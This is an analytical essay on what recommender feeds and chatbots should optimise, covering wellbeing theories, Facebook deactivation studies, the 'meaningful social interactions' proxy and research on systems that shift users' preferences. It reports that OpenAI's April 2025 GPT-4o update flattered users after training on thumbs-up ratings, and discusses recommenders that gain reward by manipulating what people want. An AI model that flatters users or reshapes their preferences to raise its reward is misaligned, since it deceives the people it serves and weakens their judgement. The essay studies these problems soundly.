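Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that feeds go wrong by ignoring second-order desires. Following Frankfurt, Brown holds that people are true to themselves, in one important sense, when they act on desires they reflectively endorse. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and deeply wishes to paint is not being true to herself in this sense, even though she goes to work every day. Brown argues that recommenders cause this kind of failure "by design", since they learn from clicks and viewing time, which are poor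 evidence of what people want to want.

As with the returning reader, the same behaviour fits several accounts of what someone wants, so viewing time alone doesn't reveal their second-order desires. To show that a feed frustrates those desires, Brown also needs evidence that people often act against them. He cites an experiment in which participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set binding ones and kept them to the last weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, though it doesn't show which posts they would rather have missed.

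Some behaviour is more informative than Brown's general claim suggests. In their study of X, Epstein and colleagues measured the correlation between the values in posts and users' stated values. It was 0.30 for the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the posts X's algorithm selected from those accounts. Among Democrats, it was 0.25 for posts they liked and 0.41 for posts they reposted. Among Republicans, it was 0.22 and 0.28. For replies, it was close to zero in both parties. The figures for likes, reposts and replies rest on only 961 actions by 149 people, and stated values aren't quite the same as second-order desires. Still, the results suggest that part of the problem is which behaviour a platform counts, and that a platform could do better without surveying users.

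Brown's own remedy is to ask people what they want recommended and to explain why they see the recommendations they do. Their answers would reveal more second-order desires, including the one the comedy viewer got from her teacher. On Frankfurt's account, such a desire has authority only if she endorses it wholeheartedly, and wholehearted endorsement would be hard to distinguish from habit or embarrassment in a survey.

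### When approval rewards flattery

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is a clear recent case of user approval misleading a company. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and it acknowledged that ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

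A thumbs-up records momentary satisfaction. Someone who shows a chatbot her business plan and reads that it is brilliant may sincerely approve of the answer. If the business fails a year later, she might regret her approval, or she might blame the economy and never regret it. If she had known that the model praised most plans, she would probably have wanted a frank assessment. OpenAI could not have learned this by rewording the rating, because she didn't know it herself.

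AI developers have since said more about what they don't want to maximise. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that OpenAI judges success less by time spent than by whether people leave having done what they came for, though the company also looks at whether they come back. OpenAI repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT when it announced its advertising plans in January 2026. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published the same month, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and that users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection.

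Anthropic's test is close to considered preference, and OpenAI's attention to return visits is close to the models that treat coming back as evidence of benefit. Both are statements of intent that outsiders can't easily check. A person may also return to a chatbot every day because it flatters her, so return visits alone would not have exposed the fault in the 2025 update.

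## Wellbeing as an objective

Some researchers and companies have proposed aiming directly at wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going for them, instead of relying on ratings or return visits. To do that, a company needs a view of what makes a life go well and a measure of it that can help decide which of two posts to show first.

### Three theories of what is good for someone

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which Parfit (1984) called hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. This division is disputed, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a larger taxonomy, but the three families are enough to show how much a feed's aim depends on the theory of wellbeing behind it.

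Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A feed built on this view would maximise its users' pleasant experience over their whole lives, including the hours away from the screen, so a funny video that makes someone lose a night's sleep might count against it.

The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*. Once plugged in, you would believe that you were writing a great novel and never find out that you weren't. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. A feed could raise the same problem if a man posted his poems online and bots wrote all the admiring comments. If he never found out, a hedonist would have to say that the comments were good for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism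 too quickly, because hedonists can reply that our common-sense dislike of the machine is itself useful for getting pleasure.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. The poet wants real readers, so the bots' comments don't give him what he wants, whatever he believes. Parfit limits the theory to desires about one's own life. If someone meets a sick stranger and hopes she recovers, and she does without his ever hearing of it, his own life hasn't gone any better. Most economists hold a desire theory of welfare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its appeal to them partly to the difficulty of measuring pleasure.

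Parfit's main objection to measuring wellbeing by adding up fulfilled desires uses the example of an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and the supply is free and unlimited. If every fulfilled desire adds to wellbeing in proportion to its strength, then addicting someone to this drug makes her life go better, which is hard to believe. A feed that gave people an urge to check it every morning and then satisfied that urge would also do very well by this standard.

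Desires that people would rather not have can still matter to their wellbeing. Someone in severe pain would rather not have the strong desire for it to stop, but it would be absurd to ignore that desire. Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be addicted. Designers who followed this view would try to give a feed the place in a user's life that she wants it to have, even if she wants to check it more often than that.

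According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit lists knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent among the good things, and being deceived or manipulated among the bad. A feed built on such a list would favour content that teaches people something or strengthens their friendships. Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, under which knowledge benefits someone only if she enjoys or wants it.

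The three theories can lead to different recommendations. Suppose a retired man wants to spend his winter watching all 4,000 recordings that a railway society has made of level crossings. He knows that he would enjoy comedies more and learn more from a history of the railways, but he still wants to watch the whole series. The next recording will bore him slightly and teach him nothing. A hedonist feed would show him a comedy, a feed that promotes knowledge would show him the history, and only a feed based on the desire theory would show him the recording. The case resembles John Rawls's example of a person who wants to spend life counting blades of grass, which many regard as an objection to desire theories. Others think that counting grass is best for the grass-counter if he is well informed and not ill.

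Parfit points out that desire theories, and the version of hedonism he discusses, describe a person's good without appealing to facts about value. They refer only to what people prefer, or would prefer if they knew the facts. Engineers may like these theories for that reason, but the claim that fulfilled preferences make a life go well is still contested, and the railway enthusiast's preferences don't establish it.

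A company can accept a theory of wellbeing without having to impose it on its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a very elitist view of what is good for people and still think it wrong to interfere with how they live.

### From theories to questionnaires

Psychologists measure wellbeing mostly by asking people about it, and their methods correspond loosely to the philosophical theories.

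*Experience sampling*, in which researchers ask people how they feel at several moments of the day, is the measure closest to hedonism. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht used it in 2024 to study Twitter and found that people's wellbeing dipped in the short term when they used the site, though some may have opened it because they already felt low. With life-satisfaction scales, researchers instead ask people to judge their life as a whole by rating how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". That is close to asking whether their global preferences are fulfilled. The two measures can give different results for the parents of a newborn, who may be exhausted most of the day but very satisfied with their lives.

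Multi-part scales resemble objective lists. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed five components: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A company that wants a single number has to weight them. If a new ranking raises positive emotion by 0.4 points and lowers relationships by 0.3, the overall score rises with equal weights but falls if relationships count one and a half times as much.

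Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, cite a review that found 45 conceptions of flourishing and 63 measures of them. They also object that questionnaires about personal happiness reflect a Western, individualist idea of the good, whereas other traditions give more weight to duty and social harmony. Translating such a questionnaire wouldn't remove that bias. Docherty and Biega think designers should at least state which idea of wellbeing they are using, so that users can disagree with it.

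Even a good measure of happiness may be of little use for judging the feed, since income, housing and access to health care also affect people's lives and a ranking algorithm can do little about them.

### The same behaviour as addiction and as success

Addiction scales measure harm. Docherty and Biega examined an eight-question scale for internet addiction, adapted from one for gambling, in which five yes answers are enough for a diagnosis. For each question, they asked what a platform would see in its records if a user's answer were yes. The middle column below follows their analysis. The last column gives how the same behaviour would likely appear in a company report that tracks only visits and viewing time.

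| Question on the scale | What the records might show | Likely reading in an engagement report |
|---|---|---|
| Do you need more and more time online to feel satisfied? | Longer sessions, with satisfaction flat or falling | Growth |
| Have you repeatedly failed to cut down? | A gap in visits, then a burst of heavy use | A lapsed user won back |
| Have you stayed online longer than you intended? | Perhaps a longer session than the system predicted | Growth |
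| Have you lied to family about your use, or risked a job over it? | Nothing | Nothing |

They conclude that only the first two of these eight are likely to leave a recognisable trace. The others concern moods, intentions and relationships that a platform normally can't observe. A session that runs longer than predicted might mean that the user lost control, or that the prediction was wrong.

The scale and the report conflict partly because they rest on different assumptions. Researchers designed the engagement metrics to capture people's desire to use a service longer and more often, on the theory that people repeat what they enjoy. Those who designed the addiction scale treated much the same desire as a possible symptom of addiction.

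Records can mislead in the other direction too. A woman who stops using an app for twelve days and then uses it for three hours a day may have failed to quit, or she may have been hiking without a signal and is catching up with her friends. Docherty and Biega also cite evidence that some heavy gamers are escaping from stress and low self-esteem. Cutting their playing time might not make them feel any better, since the stress would still be there.

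### Paid to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Morewedge and colleagues cite the 22% fall in later use from this experiment as a sign of habit. Allcott and colleagues first asked 2,743 users how much money they would need to stay off the site for a month, and the average was $180. They then randomised only the roughly three in five who had asked for less than $102, so the results don't cover the people who valued Facebook most.

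Those who left spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised.

Whether quitting was good for them depends on which result counts as wellbeing:

| Standard | Evidence | Verdict on quitting |
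|---|---|---|
| How people feel | Wellbeing up 0.09 standard deviations | Better |
| What people want, judged by their price | $180 on average to give up a month | Worse, unless somebody pays them |
| A list that includes knowledge | News knowledge down | Worse in that respect |
| A list that includes close relationships | More time with family and friends | Better in that respect |

People may have overestimated what Facebook did for them, which would reconcile the first two rows. After a month away, participants lowered their valuations, but only by $14 to $18, according to the American Economic Association. The association adds that they still valued Facebook at far more than people would pay for Netflix. However, people generally ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the comparison overstates Facebook's relative value. Participants also said they missed Facebook.

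In January 2019, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) wrote that any such bias was probably minor next to the large benefit that Facebook generates. In the abstract published in 2020, they wrote instead that the lower valuations suggest that traditional measures may overstate the benefit. Both statements are compatible with a fall of $14 to $18, because they compared it first with the $180 and later with the assumption that people make no mistakes.

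Another explanation is that people cared about something other than their mood. A woman who uses Facebook to follow her nephew's illness may feel calmer without it and still want to know how he is. If such cases are common, people were not making a mistake, and the $180 reflects something that the mood questions don't measure.

### Self-control and being left out

The screen-time experiment that Brown uses as evidence, in which most people set binding limits on their own phones, comes from *Digital Addiction* by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022). They studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They also paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks, and these participants continued to use it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31%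 of social media use.

The 31% figure depends on a modelling choice. If someone plans on Monday to spend half an hour on Instagram on Tuesday but spends an hour, the extra half hour counts as a self-control problem because the model uses her plan as the standard for judging her later choice. The figure therefore estimates how far people's use exceeds their plans. A hedonist would want to know whether they enjoyed the extra time. In their 2022 review of recommender systems, Stray and colleagues add that personalised ranking may not be the cause, since researchers have found television addictive in a similar sense.

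Other people's choices can also make a product hard to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The averages were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, both apps were good for the students. But when the researchers asked about a deactivation that included the other students, participants were willing to pay for it, an average of $28 to deactivate TikTok and $10 to deactivate Instagram.

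A student can sincerely give both answers. Suppose a world in which nobody has TikTok is worth $0 to her. If she would pay $28 to reach it, then using TikTok alongside everyone else is worth −$28. If she would need to be paid $59 to quit while everyone else stayed, then being the only one without it is worth $59 less, or −$87. She stays because −$28 is better than −$87. Her daily use reveals a real preference, and she needn't be confused or addicted, but she is still worse off than if nobody had TikTok.

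No change to the list of posts would free her, and the problem would not show up in a click log or an individual survey. If TikTok asked her whether she wanted to keep her account, she would say yes. These results are averages for students, who may fear missing out more than most people do. A grandmother who uses Instagram to see family photos could easily give the opposite answer about a world without it.

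### Changing the feed instead of leaving it

The deactivation studies compare a whole service with its absence, so they can't show which ranking would be better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared different rankings directly. It recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could rearrange, add and remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two promoted compassionate and reasoned posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from credible sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the fifth replaced them with ones that both sides would probably value.

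| Outcome | Average effect of the five alternatives |
|---|---|
| Hostility between the parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Quality of recent experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | no detectable effect |
| News knowledge | no detectable effect |
| Active time per day | Facebook −0.37 minutes, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

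The fall in hostility corresponds to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of feelings towards the two parties. That is close to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2025, after ten days of demoting hostile political posts on X. The researchers estimate that it reverses about two and a half years of growing polarisation in the United States.

The new feeds modestly reduced political hostility, slightly worsened users' experience, and made no measurable difference to wellbeing. The experiment therefore gives someone who wants only to improve users' lives no reason to adopt them. But the lack of a measurable effect isn't strong evidence that ranking doesn't matter to wellbeing. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

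The feed that added news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened users' experiences by 0.068. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by nearly as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening users' experiences. A company choosing between these two feeds might not need to weigh users' experiences against lower hostility, but it would need to decide whether it valued news in itself, even though participants who saw more news did no better on the news questions.

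### "Meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to promote "meaningful social interactions" is the best-known attempt to build wellbeing into a large feed. Stray and colleagues, in a 2021 study of how companies adjust their systems, call such interactions an explicit proxy for wellbeing. Announcing the change that January, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that research had found that connecting with people we care about is good for our wellbeing, while passively reading articles or watching videos might not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but thought the time would be better spent.

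The research he relied on was less settled than that. Some studies associate active use with better wellbeing and passive use with worse, but this may be because people who feel well write to their friends more. Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence on social media in 2022 and found it conflicting. Most of the studies also couldn't separate the effects of the ranking from those of everything else people do on a platform.

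The engineers then needed something to count. According to documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a substantial comment or a reshare counted as much as 30 likes, and an emoji reaction as much as five. Friendly contact with a cousin was now measured by actions such as commenting under her post, and interactions that took more effort counted more. But effort reflects how strongly people respond, and they also respond strongly to things that upset them.

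Comments could even reduce wellbeing on average. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of comments are friendly and each improves someone's day by 1 unit, while 30% are hostile and each worsens it by 3. The average comment is then worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. As a proxy for wellbeing, comments should then have a small negative weight, but the formula gave each substantial comment the weight of 30 likes. Only data could show whether the true average was positive, and it could change as publishers learned what drew comments.

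They do seem to have learned. The *Journal* reported that political parties in Europe told Facebook the change had led them to shift towards more negative posts, and that the company's own researchers warned of unhealthy side effects on political content and news. Facebook's staff also found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. *The Washington Post* later reported that the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and were no less active.

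A measure that rewarded comments also suited Facebook commercially, whether or not it helped users. The *Journal*'s documents show that the company had been worried about a decline in comments and other activity during 2017. In 2020, according to the same documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a fix for harmful content if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", so by then the company was protecting the proxy at some cost to users.

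Facebook might have found the problem earlier if it had checked the proxy against wellbeing, for example by asking a random group of users about their mood and relationships before and after the change. Facebook had published no such results when Stray and colleagues wrote in 2021. The 0.5% rise in the number of very satisfied users, which came out later, reflected people's opinion of Facebook, not how their lives were going.

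### Why a feed cannot simply maximise wellbeing

A company that settled on a theory and a good questionnaire would still have trouble using them to rank posts. Changes in wellbeing take weeks or months to appear, and by then the user has seen thousands of posts. In the six-month ranking experiment, the researchers recorded 196 million items, more than 11,000 for each person who installed the extension, but gave each participant at most three full surveys.

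Statistics make it nearly hopeless to trace the answers back to single posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a simple comparison needs roughly

people in each group = 16 / *d*²

An experiment needs about 2,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.09, the effect of leaving Facebook, and about 18,000 to detect an effect of 0.03. Surveying the same people beforehand reduces these numbers. If one post changed a viewer's wellbeing by 0.0001, a company would need 1.6 billion people in each group to detect the change. A company can therefore test a whole ranking formula against wellbeing, but it has to rank individual posts by another proxy that is quicker to measure. Stray and colleagues list the definition, measurement and long-term optimisation of wellbeing as open problems.

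The difficulty is smaller for a service with a narrow purpose. Researchers at Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company, matched a health app's suggested activities to each user's personality, for instance recommending social activities to extroverts, and reported a meaningful improvement in wellbeing. An app that makes one suggestion a day involves far fewer possible causes of a change in wellbeing than a feed does.

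Averages also hide differences between people. If a change makes half of users better off by 0.2 and the other half worse off by the same amount, its average effect is zero. Effects vary between places too. Leaving Facebook made Americans less polarised, but when researchers repeated the experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a measure of ethnic hostility rose. The effect there depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline networks were, apparently because Facebook gave some users rare contact with other groups. A company could in principle personalise the ranking, but Docherty and Biega point out that it would need to know each user's intentions and life offline. They don't recommend collecting such data, and suggest that platforms focus on reducing recognisable harms.

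To account for harms, we have to decide how to add up effects on different people. Suppose a million people watch a video about dieting. It gives 999,000 of them a small pleasure, worth 1 unit of wellbeing each, but sets back the other 1,000, who have an eating disorder, by 500 units each. The total is 999,000 − 500,000 = +499,000, so a feed that maximises total wellbeing should show the video. If harm to the badly off counts double, the total is −1,000 and the feed should not show it.

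Parfit describes a similar problem within one life. If small goods simply add up, a long enough life that is barely worth living is better than fifty excellent years. He rejects that conclusion, and someone who agrees with him may also doubt that mildly amusing enough viewers can make up for one person's relapse. But a rule that no amount of small pleasure can outweigh a serious harm would remove a great many videos, since almost anything can hurt somebody.

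A platform could try to avoid the choice by hiding the video only from people at risk. If it identified 900 of the 1,000 and wrongly included 1% of everyone else, the total would rise to about 939,000, or about 889,000 with harm counted double. By either count, this is much better than showing the video to everyone. But the platform would have to infer from viewing habits who is ill, and then withhold videos that some of those people had searched for.

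## When the system changes what people want

Ratings, reports of regret and life-satisfaction scores all reflect what a person thinks is worthwhile when they answer. If a feed has changed what they think is worthwhile, it has also changed the standard by which they judge the feed. In the models with two selves, both exist at once and an analyst chooses between them. When a feed has changed a person's values, the analyst can't ask the earlier self because it no longer exists.

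### One viewer, three verdicts

Suppose a man uses a video site for twenty-minute home workouts, two or three times a week. The site recommends slightly harder videos, he watches them, and it recommends harder ones still. A year later he spends an hour a day watching people train through injuries and run for thirty hours without sleep. He trains twice a day and rarely sees his old friends. He says sincerely that he loves it and that he used to be lazy. Without the site, he would have joined a colleague's running club and come to enjoy running in moderation.

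The table gives invented values for one video of each kind, where 0 means no better or worse than watching nothing.

| Preferences used to judge | Short workout | Extreme fitness video |
|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | 6 | −2 |
| Those he has after a year | 1 | 9 |
| Those he would have had without the site | 5 | 3 |

The site now offers him something worse than nothing, judged by his initial preferences. Anyone who uses this standard assumes that the preferences he had when he opened the account should take priority over those he develops later. The standard protects him from influences he would have refused, but it would also count against a course that taught him to love opera if opera had bored him before.

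Judged by his final preferences, the site has done very well. This standard assumes that his later self is the better judge, perhaps because he has tried both kinds of video. That is often reasonable, but it ignores how he came to prefer one of them. A company could do well by this standard by making people want whatever was easiest to supply. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a cooking robot that finds it can easily persuade its owner to order toast, so it no longer has to bake cakes.

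The preferences he would have had without the site also favour the short workout, but by a smaller margin. This standard removes the site's influence, but it assumes that whatever influences would have replaced it are acceptable. If his colleague had talked him into thirty-hour races, the result could be the opposite. Nobody can observe these preferences, and "without the site" might mean no videos at all, a newest-first list or a competitor's recommendations.

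Asking for his considered preference doesn't clearly settle the matter either, because he would start reflecting from the values he acquired during the year.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system built to maximise clicks gets the most clicks by making its users more predictable. He thinks people with more extreme political views are easier to predict. Computing's *Social media* reports that in his BBC Reith Lectures he called such algorithms more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in. Russell is claiming that changing users would increase clicks, that these systems can change them, and that they have done so. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

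A site's incentive to narrow a viewer's taste can depend on how many videos it can recommend at once. Suppose the fitness viewer at first wants a workout video on a third of evenings, a cooking video on a third and comedy on the rest, and the site can't tell which he wants on a given evening. If it can recommend only one video, it is right a third of the time. If he comes to want workout videos on 80% of evenings, it can be right 80% of the time by always recommending one. But a site that can recommend three videos could offer one of each kind and satisfy him every evening, so it would gain nothing by narrowing his taste.

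Changing users' tastes may also benefit a recommender system in ways besides making users more predictable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add that a site may have more material for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. They find that systems that maximise engagement over a long period have a direct incentive to change users. These systems usually use *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can. A *myopic* system, which considers only the next response, doesn't plan such changes, though it may still cause them.

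A recommender system's ability to change what people want is easier to show in simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard reinforcement-learning program learned to recommend media in a way that changed simulated users' preferences. Real people's preferences can also change. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people come to like what they see often. They also cite an experiment in which researchers secretly changed participants' recorded answers, and the participants often adjusted their views to match.

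A real system would still have to discover which recommendations change people in ways that serve its objective. It can measure at once whether the viewer clicks on a video tonight, but that video's effect on his tastes next year is mixed up with the effects of thousands of others. The benefit of changing his tastes could easily be too hard to detect, or tiny compared with the benefit of showing him what he already likes. People may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. The model relies partly on the theory that opinions return to a baseline after temporary changes. If that holds for fitness videos, the viewer's old tastes should come back once he watches fewer of them.

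The evidence is weakest on whether recommender systems actually change what people want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for these ideas as mixed and complain that almost every paper seems to define them differently. The experiments in which people left Facebook or saw re-ranked feeds found modest changes in political attitudes, but they don't show that an algorithm favoured certain attitudes because those attitudes made people predictable.

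Extreme videos also attract clicks immediately, so a myopic system might recommend just as many of them. Harm to users does not imply that their preferences have changed either. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender left viewers worse off by exploiting weaknesses that stayed fixed. Russell's suggestion that a few lines of code have contributed to a resurgence of fascism goes far beyond this evidence.

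A lasting change in behaviour does not necessarily mean that people's preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence, including changes in the categories of content in people's feeds, suggests that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign. A user may therefore behave differently for months because the system has detected a preference she already had.

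The same might be true of the fitness viewer. As Ashton and Franklin put it, one can't know whether a system is doing a really good job or has altered its users so that it seems to be. To help find out, a company could randomly assign people to a myopic or a long-term recommender and, at the start and end of a year, ask both groups to choose from the same varied set of videos. Russell's claim would gain support if the long-term system narrowed people's choices more and got extra engagement as a result. The company would still have to decide whether the narrower tastes were worse.

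### Penalising unfamiliar changes

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before launching it. They assume a known relation between preferences and choices, and train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose to learn how preferences develop. They then simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.

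To judge the result, they define a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspicious. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which they call a *natural preference shift*. They measure departures by comparing how much the user values his videos now with how much he would value the same videos under the safe preferences:

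distance = sum over time of (value by current preferences − value by safe preferences)

If we use the third row of the fitness table for the natural shift, an extreme video adds 9 − (−2) = 11 to the distance from his initial preferences and 9 − 3 = 6 to the distance from his natural ones. The new objective adds ordinary engagement to the video's value under each safe standard. With equal weights, an extreme video scores 9 − 2 + 3 = 10. A feed of short workouts that left his tastes unchanged would score 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 per video, even though its engagement is only 6, compared with 9 for the extreme video.

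Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The table gives the total value of what each recommender led people to choose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with safe standards added | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

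The ordinary long-term recommender pushed most users towards the same tastes, and the myopic one did so to a lesser degree. Adding the safe standards largely prevented this. The method worked nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52, when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the true one. Engagement fell by about 30%, which the researchers call slight but few companies would accept.

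The experiment shows that the method can prevent a change when there is an incentive to cause it. It doesn't show how common that incentive is, because Carroll and colleagues built it in by making users less random in certain regions of taste. The sum is also a partly circular measure of success, since the third recommender was the only one in the table optimised for it.

Random recommendations are a poor substitute for life without a recommender. Random videos would show the fitness viewer cricket highlights and tax advice, whereas without a recommender he would have had a running club. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could take in all the available content and control his own development, but no such person exists. They also accept that their penalty will apply to some harmless changes in preferences.

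### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which preferences a system should serve if its own actions can alter them. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

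In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, in which case he returns to his natural state. In that state he never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he always wants to see it. He rates the first showing at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that adds up his reactions gets a total of zero after the second showing and a positive total from the third onwards.

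Carroll and colleagues generalise this in a theorem about a simple setting with two states of mind and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. The theorem is about the best possible strategy and doesn't imply that a real training process would find that strategy.

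They compare eight objectives, each of which seems sensible at first.

| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to make Bob a believer |
| Final reward | Satisfaction with the whole period, by his last preferences | It can pay to change him even in a single step, because only the changed man judges |
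| Initial reward | Satisfaction by his first preferences | It can hold him to views he would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Satisfaction by the preferences he would have had without the system | It gives up on helping him develop further than he would have alone, and may still influence him badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, but only by means that leave his natural development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing at all |
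| Myopic reward | The next response only | It can favour clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | A result that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as good as inaction, and that can't improve for one set without getting worse for another | Often only inaction qualifies |

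Serving people's initial preferences can even lead a system to change them as people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every later day at −10.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues model clickbait as something that pleases a user now but lowers her trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a system that adds up Bob's reactions is safe for him only if it looks no more than two steps ahead.

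ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. In the fitness example, it rules out the extreme video, which scores −2 under the viewer's initial preferences. It allows the short workout, which scores above 0 under all three sets of preferences in the table. But a recommendation must be acceptable under every set of preferences the viewer could develop. If a different feed could have made him find all exercise tedious, the site may not recommend the workout either.

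These small examples prove that each objective can fail, not that it fails often. But Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of a person's possible preferences and how they change, so better data wouldn't remove the failures. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. The −100 might be his reaction to a first violin lesson, and the +100 his later love of playing. The two cases are mathematically identical, but most people would distinguish the violin from the conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

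### Sour grapes

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before recommender systems existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster objected to this adjustment when it happens without the person's awareness or control. He contrasted it with *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is possible.

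The simulated users in the 2022 experiment resemble the fox because they move towards "convenient" preferences, ones they expect the recommender to satisfy. The fitness viewer resembles the fox less. His feed has narrowed what he sees, but he can still search for cooking videos whenever he likes. He has also come to love the videos he sees often, while the fox came to despise the grapes he couldn't reach.

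Martha Nussbaum used the idea to criticise welfare measures based on satisfaction. She described women in India who had not regarded their malnutrition or lack of clean water as wrong until they learned that other arrangements were possible. A survey might have found them content. She also noted that adaptation can be good for people, as when a child gives up wanting to fly like a bird. A preference is therefore not bad just because it adapted to circumstances, and Nussbaum used a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and friendship, to judge which adapted preferences were bad.

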